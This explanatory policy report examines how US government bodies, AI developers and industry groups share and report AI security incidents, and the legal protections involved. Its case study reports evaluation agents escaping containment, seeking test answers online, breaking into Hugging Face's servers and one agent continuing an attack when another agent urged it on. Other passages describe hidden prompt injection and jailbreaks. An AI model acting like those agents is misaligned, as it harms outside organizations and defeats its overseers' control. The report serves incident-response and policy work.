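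The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. It deals mainly with software flaws, many of which advanced AI models can now find. Suppose models at three companies find the same bug in the document reader that Alder and Birch use. Without coordination, the reader's developer gets three reports, and three teams may spend a week confirming the same bug. Gold Eagle can have one team check the bug, decide how urgent it is and help get the fix to users.

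Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a group of leading AI developers and providers of essential services. The group includes developers of open-source models, but the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, didn't name any. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritizing vulnerabilities by the day of the announcement.

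This would help with the break-in at Alder, which began with a software bug, but not much with the phone fraud or the misdirected medical records, because neither has a patch to distribute. The order defines the job as scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirming them and getting them fixed, although the White House promised to deliver "threat and remediation information", which could eventually include more than bugs.

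The second body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4 and named after the administration's preferred term for AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that its job is to coordinate the federal government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. The task force would also consult consumers and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

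Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also told AI developers to report incidents. If the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter, they will end in mid-February 2027.

One of the task force's three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response, another with private infrastructure operators and the third with law enforcement. At a meeting on November 12, members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks made with AI without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, stressed that these were possible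 approaches and that the task force had not adopted any rules.

Before it could use such a system, Alder would need to know what counts as an incident, where to send the report, and who can read it. Birch would need to know whether it would receive anything. Under some reporting rules, companies could report every incident to a federal office that sends no warnings back. That would help officials understand the problem but wouldn't protect Birch.

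| | Gold Eagle | AI task force | AI-ISAC as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads it | The Treasury, with other agencies | The director of national intelligence | Undecided; DHS leads the planning |
| Main subject | Software flaws, especially those found by AI | Federal policy on AI risks, including incident reporting | Threats to AI security |
| What Alder could report | A bug in its document reader | Undecided | Probably the phone fraud |
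| What Birch might receive | News of the bug and a fix | Undecided | A warning about similar frauds |
| Status in early December 2026 | Operating since July | Meeting since October | Not established |

Neither body works like an ISAC, because government agencies lead both and an ISAC belongs to its members. Gold Eagle comes closer because it handles a steady flow of information and passes some of it on. The government could build an AI-ISAC by widening Gold Eagle's remit to cover attacks on AI models and failures of AI agents, and the task force could write the reporting rules for such a centre. There is no public sign that the government has decided to do either.

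CISA has worked with ISACs for years and was helping to plan the AI-ISAC, but it has been absent from the public discussion of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency may also have had trouble taking on more work, since Andersen said in February that it was trying to rebuild its depleted staff. The Senate Commerce Committee letter of November 17 urged Clayton to bring CISA and NIST together with AI developers, security companies and infrastructure operators. The first priority it listed was finding and fixing software flaws faster, which is largely the job the government had already given to Gold Eagle.

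## Sharing among AI developers: the Frontier Model Forum and SAFE

AI developers have started their own efforts to share threat information without waiting for the government to set up an AI-ISAC. Six large developers share it through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. A much larger group of technology organizations backs SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which was proposed in August 2026. The two groups have few members in common. The July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems involved a company from each group, since OpenAI belongs to the Forum and Hugging Face helped draft SAFE.

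### What the Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In March 2025, member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information about the most advanced models. The Forum also had to set up legal and technical arrangements so that competitors could talk frankly without giving away trade secrets or breaking antitrust law.

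Anything they share has to fit one of three categories:

- flaws that could compromise a model, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats from people trying to get into a model or manipulate it, including their methods and indicators
- "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computers or acting autonomously

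The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, including threat detection, safety testing and fixing flaws in their own systems. For example, one developer might warn another that a certain string of characters gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The second developer can try the string on its own model and train the model to resist it, but can't use the warning to win over the first developer's customers.

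The Forum reports that sharing in the first year led to concrete security improvements at member companies and helped produce resources for dealing with misuse. It doesn't describe any of the improvements or give the number of warnings, so outsiders have little more evidence for judging the sharing than they have for MITRE's initiative. Members can judge it better because, in a group of only six companies, everyone can see who never contributes.

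The brief does not mention distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Suppose a company opens 5,000 accounts with one developer under false names, asks millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. When the developer closes the accounts, the company moves on to a second developer. The first developer could help the second by sharing the payment details and network addresses linked to the accounts. The false names could make the company's access unauthorized, so this information would arguably fit the Forum's category of threats. Members can use shared information only for safety and security, and much of the damage from distillation is commercial, but a member could argue that safety is also at stake because the copied model might lack the original's safeguards. The agreement may well allow this kind of sharing, but the brief is not evidence that members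 have done it.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum argues that people confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Alder's misdirected medical records illustrate all three. Information sharing would be Alder warning Birch that a claims agent can attach the wrong file. It is usually voluntary and continuous, and each side gives and receives information. Incident reporting would be Alder notifying a regulator because the law requires it. A particular event triggers the report, and the information goes one way. Incident response is what Alder does to limit the damage, such as cutting off the agent's email and asking the wrong recipient to delete the records.

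A rule that suits one of these activities can undermine another. If a regulator could treat Alder's warning to Birch as a formal report, Alder's lawyers would tell the staff to stop talking to Birch. If the law required the root cause within three days, Alder would have to guess. And if the regulator received 500 reports but had nobody to act on them, the reports would not protect anyone. The Forum also warns that a broad legal definition of "incident" would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. It recommends leaving most near misses to voluntary sharing.

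The Forum's members have an interest in keeping reporting laws narrow, since the laws would apply to them. Even so, the point about lawyers seems right, and it also applies to voluntary schemes if the government can see what members submit.

SAFE combines elements of all three. As is usual in information sharing, companies would choose whether to join, and their reports would be confidential. Members would have to report specific events by a deadline, as under a reporting law, but to an industry group rather than a regulator. They would also have to warn affected organizations quickly, which is part of incident response.

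### What SAFE would ask of its members

SAFE is a project of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in late July without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). The draft of SAFE followed on August 4. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. Amazon joined the alliance the same day, and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Microsoft among the members contributing tools, so at least two companies belong to both the alliance and the Forum. They might not be able to pass warnings from one to the other, because the Forum's nine permitted uses of information don't include relaying it to another exchange.

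SAFE would be open to AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Alder could therefore join alongside the developer of its model, which it might not be able to do in an AI-ISAC. Members would have to report certain near misses, and any incident in which an AI system:

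- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorization
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized

Alder's misdirected medical records seem to count as a breach of confidential information, even though no attacker was involved. The phone fraud is harder to classify, because the model did not break into anything or reveal any secrets. ATLAS, by contrast, can code the fraud but not the misdirected email. A company reporting both might need two schemes.

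Members would also preserve evidence, including the prompts, a step-by-step trace of the agent's actions, its calls to other software, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. TinyFish, a company that quotes the draft in its newsletter, adds records of human interventions. The list resembles the one that Pustozerova and colleagues drew up with their experts. These records would help Alder work out what went wrong, but they could also help somebody sue it.

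A member must warn affected organizations as soon as possible. It has 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data and four business days to send SAFE a confidential report. A preliminary public report is due within 30 days and an update on remediation within 90. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the public report has an exception for "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company facing a lawsuit could probably use that exception to withhold its public report for a long time.

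SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend controls. Its reviews would cover the model and its safeguards, as well as the tools, monitoring, staff and suppliers around it. This breadth makes sense because the fix for Alder's agent was a change to its permissions rather than a better model.

Under the draft, governance would be independent, with no single vendor controlling the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". This should reassure companies that don't want a regulator running the exchange, although much depends on whether observers could read confidential reports.

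CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by the former UN development official Gabriel Accascina, objects that the draft gives no role to an international public institution. Accascina contrasts this with aviation, where reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The member companies would end up defining what counts as an AI incident, and their definitions would be hard to change once reports had accumulated during a trial phase. Accascina also worries about who decides what to publish, and suggests keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public by default. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but could not withhold a lesson on its own.

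That default would help Birch, which could use the lessons without joining, and the many developers of open models who will never be members. Lessons that double as instructions for an attack are harder to handle, and Accascina allows narrow, time-limited exceptions for them.

SAFE was still a proposal a month after the draft came out. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as the current request for comments. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when the draft appeared. Without them, SAFE would receive reports of many of the most important incidents only from the victims.

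### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and meant to keep them off the internet. The models, working as agents, got online anyway, searched for the answers to the test, and attacked Hugging Face as a possible source. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from July 9 to July 13 and reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents still ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

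Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and went public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible.

Neither did OpenAI. On July 17, by its own account, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to investigate strange activity on their network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced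 two of them because of the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21. Its outside advisers included CrowdStrike, which helped draft SAFE. The table shows how SAFE's deadlines would have applied if OpenAI had been a member, counting from July 20, when it made the connection.

| What SAFE would require | Deadline | What happened |
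|---|---|---|
| Warn affected organizations | As soon as possible | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20, and was still notifying other services on July 28 |
| Tell exposed customers | July 23 | OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face was still checking its own on July 16 |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | July 24 | OpenAI had made a public statement on July 21 |
| Publish preliminary findings | August 19 | OpenAI added details on July 28 and gave a talk on August 5 |
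| Give an update on remediation | October 18 | OpenAI published a technical report and a plan of action on August 26 |

OpenAI went public three days before SAFE would have required its confidential report, and it published its plan more than seven weeks before the last deadline. SAFE would not have sped up OpenAI's disclosures, but everyone else would have known when to expect them. Fortune (2026) reported that on July 24 executives at other AI companies were demanding more information, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The deadlines would matter more for a company that was less willing to talk, or whose victim had not already gone public.

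The early accounts also contained errors. On July 21 OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never planned to release. Hugging Face corrected the length of the attack and its description of the datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On July 30 it also corrected its account of who had set up an outside application that the agents used, saying it was an unknown third party. This makes warning "affected organizations" harder, because OpenAI could not warn somebody it couldn't identify. The company hosting the application would have to pass the message on.

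### What an exchange could have added

The connection between the two investigations emerged only because OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. If both companies had belonged to an exchange and Hugging Face had sent it the name of the agents' storage account on July 16, OpenAI could have searched its logs for that name and perhaps recognized its models several days earlier. The delay mattered because the agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of one of its research clusters.

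This is a good argument for sharing indicators quickly, but it depends little on the details of SAFE. None of the five deadlines requires SAFE to send anything out, and a confidential report that its analysts held until the public findings came out would not have helped OpenAI. An ordinary ISAC feed could have delivered the indicators if both companies had subscribed to it. The Forum could not have, because Hugging Face isn't a member.

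An exchange might have helped more before the attack. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and getting internet access they were not supposed to have. On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI removed their access and reported a flaw to the developer of the server's software. It restarted its evaluations on July 7, and agents were online again by the next day.

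If the events of late May had counted as a near miss, a report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the break-in. Another developer might then have checked its own tests for the same behaviour or questioned OpenAI about it. OpenAI's later investigation found a more serious event from the same period, in which agents had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. That looks like unauthorized access to another company's system, which would make it a reportable incident under the draft.

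But OpenAI could report only what the people responsible for reporting knew. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders handling the July 5 response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen some of them in May. A reporting duty can't by itself get information like this to the people who need it. A short list of reportable events might have helped a little, by giving the team in May a reason to tell the security department.

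SAFE could also compare incidents across companies. Muncaster notes that Anthropic's models had attacked real targets during tests too, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported harmful activity by models from both companies. A company investigating only its own incident might blame one faulty server, but an analyst with several companies' records could check whether they had made the same mistake, such as testing a model's hacking skills with less monitoring than they use for customers. OpenAI concluded that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning, which had not been running on these evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Any developer could check its own evaluations for the same gap.

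### When a model thinks its target is simulated

Under the draft, intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company must report an incident even if its model treated the target as part of a simulation.

Suppose a developer tests a model on an imitation freight company called Cedar, which shares its name with a real company. The model gets online, finds the real Cedar and copies its customer files. Its reasoning includes the assumption that this must be part of the exercise. The real Cedar still needs to change its passwords that day, because its files have been taken.

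The Hugging Face case gives a second reason for the rule, because "the model" may not have had a single belief. One of OpenAI's agents reasoned that it was attacking a real third party and that this was arguably unauthorized. It paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to take part. If the duty to report had depended on intent, OpenAI would have had to decide which agents' intent counted.

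OpenAI published these passages on August 26, more than five weeks after it disclosed its role. Hugging Face could not have seen them in July, and at first it didn't know whose model to ask about. A test based on intent would therefore leave the decision to the developer, which holds the records and has the most to gain from an innocent explanation.

However, the rule can exclude useful reports. For example, a model in a sealed simulation might believe it has found a real hospital and try to shut down the hospital's computers. This wouldn't match any of the listed incidents because nobody outside is affected, but other developers would probably learn more from it than from the honest mistake about Cedar. SAFE could treat it as a near miss, but only if its definition takes account of what the model believed.

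Intent also affects the remedy. The developer in the Cedar case should stop using real companies' names in its tests and block the model's access to the internet. A model that knowingly attacks a hospital also needs different training and closer monitoring. So a report should include what the model appeared to believe, but this shouldn't decide whether the company has to file one.

### When a probe fails

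Suppose Alder's claims agent is checking a hospital bill. It finds a password in an old email and tries to log in to the hospital's records system, but the login fails. The agent has not accessed anything or revealed any confidential information. If it stops there, the event is at most a near miss.

Now suppose that Alder's staff notice the attempt on Friday, suspect that it is unauthorized and leave the agent running. The agent tries other passwords all weekend and never gets in. The draft would apparently make this reportable, whatever the agent's intent, because the agent kept probing after its operator had become suspicious. This gives companies a small incentive not to monitor their agents, since without monitoring Alder would have had no suspicions and might have had nothing to report.

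Counting failed probes as near misses would reduce that problem and produce the reports that Krell expects to be the most valuable. OpenAI's timeline supports Krell's expectation. On May 8 an agent tried and failed to get internet access, and this was the best warning available before other agents succeeded by May 26.

The difficulty is that so many attempts fail. Most of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face did, and nobody would want a separate report on each. SAFE could ask for one report per campaign, but agents are also denied access during ordinary work, often because they have misread an instruction. If Alder had to report every refused login, its analysts would spend their time filling in forms, and SAFE's analysts would have trouble finding the few reports that mattered. The Forum objects to broad definitions for this reason, and the objection applies to a private exchange almost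 as much as to a law.

A workable rule would be to report a failed probe if it targeted another organization's system and only that organization's defences stopped it. Only the hospital's login page kept Alder's agent from the patients' records, so Alder would report even the single attempt. If Alder's own firewall had blocked the agent first, Alder could record the attempt and fix the problem without reporting it. This rule would not cover the attempt of May 8, which took place on OpenAI's own network, so SAFE would need a separate rule for agents that try to escape a test. Alder could explain in two sentences that its agent used a password from an old email and that it has now removed the agent's access to the mailbox. Birch could check its own agent for the same access that day.

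## Confidentiality: handling rules and legal protection

In its two-sentence report, Alder admits that its agent tried to get into a hospital's records with a password it should never have used. Before Alder sends the report to anyone, its lawyers will want to know who may read it, what those readers may do with it, and whether a court, a regulator or a journalist could get hold of it. A label on the report can specify who may read it, and agreements among the readers mostly determine what they may do with it. Whether outsiders can get it depends on the law, which in the United States mainly means the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). People easily confuse the act with the agency CISA, and Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that one senator accused another of doing so in the dispute over renewing the act.

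### Labels that limit who may read a report

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that tell a recipient how far a piece of information may travel. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to pass the information on more widely has to ask. Alder could share some part of the hospital incident at every level:

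| Label | Who may see it | What Alder might share |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people in the conversation | On a call with the hospital's security chief: the old email lists a second password, which may still work |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | The log of the agent's attempts, sent to the hospital |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus clients of that organization who need to know | The agent's settings, sent to the supplier that built it |
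| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A rule for spotting agents that log in to outside systems, sent through FS-ISAC |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to keep passwords out of any mailbox an agent can read |

The choice between the two amber labels could matter a lot to Birch. If Alder marked the settings AMBER+STRICT, the supplier could fix Alder's agent but couldn't warn Birch, even if Birch had bought the same agent.

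TLP has no legal force of its own. A company that leaks an amber report may stop receiving reports, but it usually faces no other penalty. CISA 2015 adds a little legal backing. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), the official guide to the act from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, says that an organization receiving threat information must respect lawful restrictions the sender placed on it. An amber label is presumably such a restriction, so Birch might lose the act's protection if it ignored one.

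AI tools make it easier to break a label's rules by accident. If an analyst at the hospital pastes Alder's log into a chatbot that another company runs, the log has left the hospital, which AMBER+STRICT seems to forbid even if no person at the other company reads it. Alder could avoid the problem by stating whether recipients may use outside AI tools.

The labels also don't limit what a permitted reader does with the information. Birch could read a GREEN report about Alder's agent and tell its sales staff to mention it to Alder's customers without naming the source. The Frontier Model Forum's list of nine permitted uses addresses this problem. CISA 2015 has a looser limit. It protects information only if companies share it for a "cybersecurity purpose", meaning to protect a system or the information on it from a threat or vulnerability.

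### Reporting an AI incident to the agency CISA

In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents to the government. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is the part of CISA that works with companies on shared threats. CISA wrote the playbook after two exercises in 2024 in which government and industry staff rehearsed responses to fictional AI incidents.

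A report should describe what happened and when, how the company noticed, which AI systems were involved, and any indicators or fixes it has found. Alder can add a TLP label. The agency's analysts check the report and compare it with what they already know. They may then warn other agencies, companies and foreign partners, as far as the label allows.

Reporting this way is voluntary and doesn't replace any report Alder must make to a regulator. For legal protection, the playbook relies on CISA 2015, which covers less than a company might want to send. Suppose Alder emails the agency the text of a hostile prompt, along with three paragraphs on how a tight budget left nobody watching the agent. The act probably protects the prompt but not the three paragraphs, because nobody needs those paragraphs to recognize the attack.

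### What CISA 2015 protects

The act covers two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify a threat or vulnerability. This is broader than what a security analyst calls an indicator, because it includes not only hashes and addresses but also methods of attack, flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and the harm an incident caused. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability, such as a firewall rule. It can't damage or break into another organization's system.

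Much then depends on what counts as a "cybersecurity threat". The act defines this as an action, on or through a computer system, that may lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. An action that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service does not count.

Before sharing an indicator, Alder has to remove any personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. With a phishing email, for example, DHS and DOJ would let a company share the sender's address but usually not the names of the employees who received it. If a fraudster hid a hostile prompt in a claim, Alder could presumably share the fraudster's account name but not the names of other customers in the same file. DHS and DOJ also advise particular care with messages that users wrote, which include most of what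 people type into a language model, because they are more likely to contain sensitive details.

Bulk data is another difficulty. The entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive probably wouldn't qualify, because most of the files have nothing to do with the attack. The same limit applies to bulk network logs, and seems to apply to an agent's complete record of prompts, reasoning and actions, even though an investigator would want the whole record. Alder would need to pick out the relevant parts, but could include some context, such as a description of what the agent normally does, if others need it to understand the attack.

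The protections depend on who receives the information:

| Protection | Sharing with Birch or an ISAC | Sharing with the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can sue over the sharing itself | Yes | Yes, but only by certain routes |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes | Not needed |
| Exemption from public records requests | Not needed, since private companies don't answer them | Yes |
| Sharing doesn't waive legal privilege | Not promised in the guidance | Yes |
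| Limits on use by regulators | Only if the information later goes to the government under the act | Yes |

The approved routes to the government include an automatic feed, a web form and email to the agency CISA, as well as follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already submitted and communications with its own federal regulator about a threat. According to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, the law creates no duty to act on information a company receives, so Birch doesn't take on a new obligation by reading Alder's warning.

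State and local governments don't get the liability or antitrust protection, except when they run services such as water or electricity. Many members of the Multi-State ISAC therefore share without those two protections, although they get the others.

### Courts, regulators and competitors

The records exemption stops a journalist from using a freedom of information request to get Alder's indicator from an agency, but it doesn't make Alder's own files secret. If the hospital sued Alder, the hospital's lawyers could presumably still demand the agent's logs in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can require evidence from the other. Advice from Alder's lawyers would normally be privileged, so Alder could refuse to hand it over. Alder doesn't lose that privilege by sharing the advice with the federal government under the act, but it might by sending it to Birch. The text of the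 act on govinfo also allows disclosure in a criminal prosecution when another law requires it.

A regulator can't use a shared indicator to take action against a company's lawful activity, though it can use one to help write cybersecurity rules. Because this protection covers only lawful activity, Alder is still exposed if the incident broke a privacy law. Sharing under the act also doesn't satisfy any duty to report the incident, so the regulator may learn of it through a required report. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, will also require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the agency CISA. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, and the White House has been reviewing it since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

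Antitrust law bars competitors from colluding. The act lets them exchange threat information and help one another deal with attacks, but Alder and Birch still can't use a security meeting to agree on prices. The antitrust risk of sharing may have been small even before the act. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission repeated a view from 2000 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

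The exemption has gaps for AI developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can tell one another that a model could help make a biological weapon, but the exemption probably doesn't apply because this isn't a threat to a computer system. It probably wouldn't cover an agreement to delay releasing such models either. The developers would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law and the terms of their own agreement.

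### Four AI incidents under the definitions

CISA 2015 doesn't specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) points out. Its definitions still cover attacks that use AI against ordinary networks. For example, the think tank CNAS (2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's model for 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign. The group was breaking into computer systems, so its methods count as indicators under the act whether a person or a model carried them out.

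Other incidents are harder to classify. The middle column of the table follows from the wording of the definitions, but the last column is interpretation, and a court might disagree with it.

| Incident | Clear from the wording | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to steal a model | Breaking in to copy the weights is a threat | Copying the model by collecting its answers may be one |
| Hostile prompt hidden in a document | A method of defeating a security control is an indicator | The prompt counts if it makes an agent leak or change data |
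| Harmful output with no attacker | A threat involves an unauthorized attempt to cause harm | The output doesn't count, but a missing safeguard might |
| An agent's own unauthorized access | Unauthorized access to confidential data is a threat | It doesn't matter that no person ordered it |

It is unclear whether the act covers model theft by distillation. A rival can distill a model by querying it through thousands of false accounts, without accessing the file containing the weights. The act doesn't apply if the rival only broke a consumer agreement. But that exclusion doesn't cover business contracts, and the false names suggest that the developer never authorized the access. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but he still wanted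 Congress to add distillation attacks.

Suppose a repair invoice contains a hidden prompt, white text telling Alder's agent to email its customer list to an outside address. Under the act, a vulnerability can be any attribute of software that could help somebody defeat a security control, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in text it reads seems to qualify. A rule for detecting the prompt closely resembles one of the guidance's examples of a defensive measure, a signature for spotting a phishing campaign. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison is a less certain case, because the filter it defeats protects people, and the chatbot's own data and software are unharmed.

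A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to somebody who asked in good faith isn't under attack. Alder's misdirected medical records look closer to a security incident, because a customer lost confidentiality. But the agent was using permissions that Alder had given it, and the guidance excludes authorized activity that happens to cause harm. Alder would do better to describe the missing approval step than the accident, because the act's definition of a vulnerability includes flaws in a process or procedure, even ones that haven't hurt anybody. The missing step is also what Birch most needs to know about.

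The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of an agent's own unauthorized access. The act refers to an "action" without specifying who or what must take it, so Hugging Face could have shared the name of the agents' storage account as an indicator before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI could have shared the name with the same protection, which would cover a lawsuit over sharing the name but not one over the break-in.

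### A law that keeps expiring

Congress passed CISA 2015 with a ten-year term and has not agreed on a long-term renewal. The act lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. The February renewal ran to September 30, and a stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11, 2026. Bureaucracy Times reported on November 23 that negotiations were still deadlocked. The act's protections will end within days unless Congress acts.

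Companies could still share information during the lapses, but the act didn't protect new exchanges. It isn't clear whether Congress has since restored that protection retroactively. Suppose that on October 20, 2025, Alder warned FS-ISAC about an attack. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February renewal as retroactive to September 30, 2025, which would cover the warning. But guidance from the agency CISA, which Bureaucracy Times used for the dates of both lapses, treats them as periods without protection. Alder would be wise to get legal advice before relying on the retroactive renewal.

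The dispute is mainly about online speech, not threat information. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't support a long renewal unless it also bars officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds want to renew the act for ten years without changes. In July the House passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 industry groups have asked negotiators to keep that provision.

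Renewing the act for ten years without changes would end the uncertainty about when it expires but keep definitions that Congress wrote before generative AI. Daniel suggested renewing it unchanged for a medium term, which would give Congress time to rewrite the definitions. That seems a sensible compromise, as long as Congress doesn't miss the next deadline too.

### Meetings without a legal shield

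Companies have also lost a protected forum for talking to officials, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and make their records public, but CIPAC was exempt. DHS dismantled it in March 2025, according to *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), from the think tank FDD. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, followed in July 2026 without CIPAC's legal protection.

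CISA 2015 fills only part of the gap. If Alder's security chief describes the hostile invoice at an ANCHOR-CI meeting, the description is probably exempt from public records requests. Protection from lawsuits is less certain, because speaking at a meeting is an approved route only if Alder has already submitted the prompt and is following up. A remark that Alder can't afford to hire more analysts probably wouldn't count as an indicator. The safest course would be to email the prompt to the agency CISA first and discuss it afterwards. That works for a particular attack, but not for the open-ended conversations that CIPAC made possible.

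### Does legal protection increase sharing?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) on November 20. GAO interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and better sharing of threat information is one of GAO's 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, and GAO raised long-term liability protection as a possible remedy.

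An earlier report, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), found that policies and actions under the act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. The 35 industry groups made a stronger claim in their November 1 letter, that the speed at which defenders share information "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". But companies would want protection from lawsuits whether or not it made them share more, so the letter is weak evidence for that claim.

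The lapses were a rough test of the claim. If companies shared mainly because of the act, they should have shared much less when it lapsed. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. His account is more convincing than the letter, because he supports renewal and had no obvious reason to play down the damage.

Still, this was one person's impression, and the lapses were a poor test of the act's effect. The second lasted only three days. The first coincided with a government shutdown, and the same funding bill ended the shutdown and restored the act, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. Even if data had shown a fall in reports to the government, the reason might have been that fewer officials were at work. Companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress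 to renew the act.

Legal protection may remove one obstacle to sharing, but it evidently hasn't made companies the main contributors to the government's automatic feed. Companies have had legal protection for contributing to it for most of the past decade, yet the Congressional Research Service reports that the feed mainly distributes indicators from government agencies. Daniel noted that the agency CISA was sending fewer alerts and attributed this to cuts in staff and funding, which renewing the act would not reverse.

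Legal uncertainty probably harms newcomers most. Daniel thought it might have discouraged organizations from starting to share, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that the short renewals make it hard for companies to plan. A bank that has shared through FS-ISAC for twenty years got its lawyers' approval long ago. Alder's lawyers would be considering its first report about an AI agent under a law that expires in less than a week and whose definitions may not cover the incident. The effect could therefore be larger for AI than Daniel's remark suggests, although nobody appears to have measured it.

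### Protection without impunity

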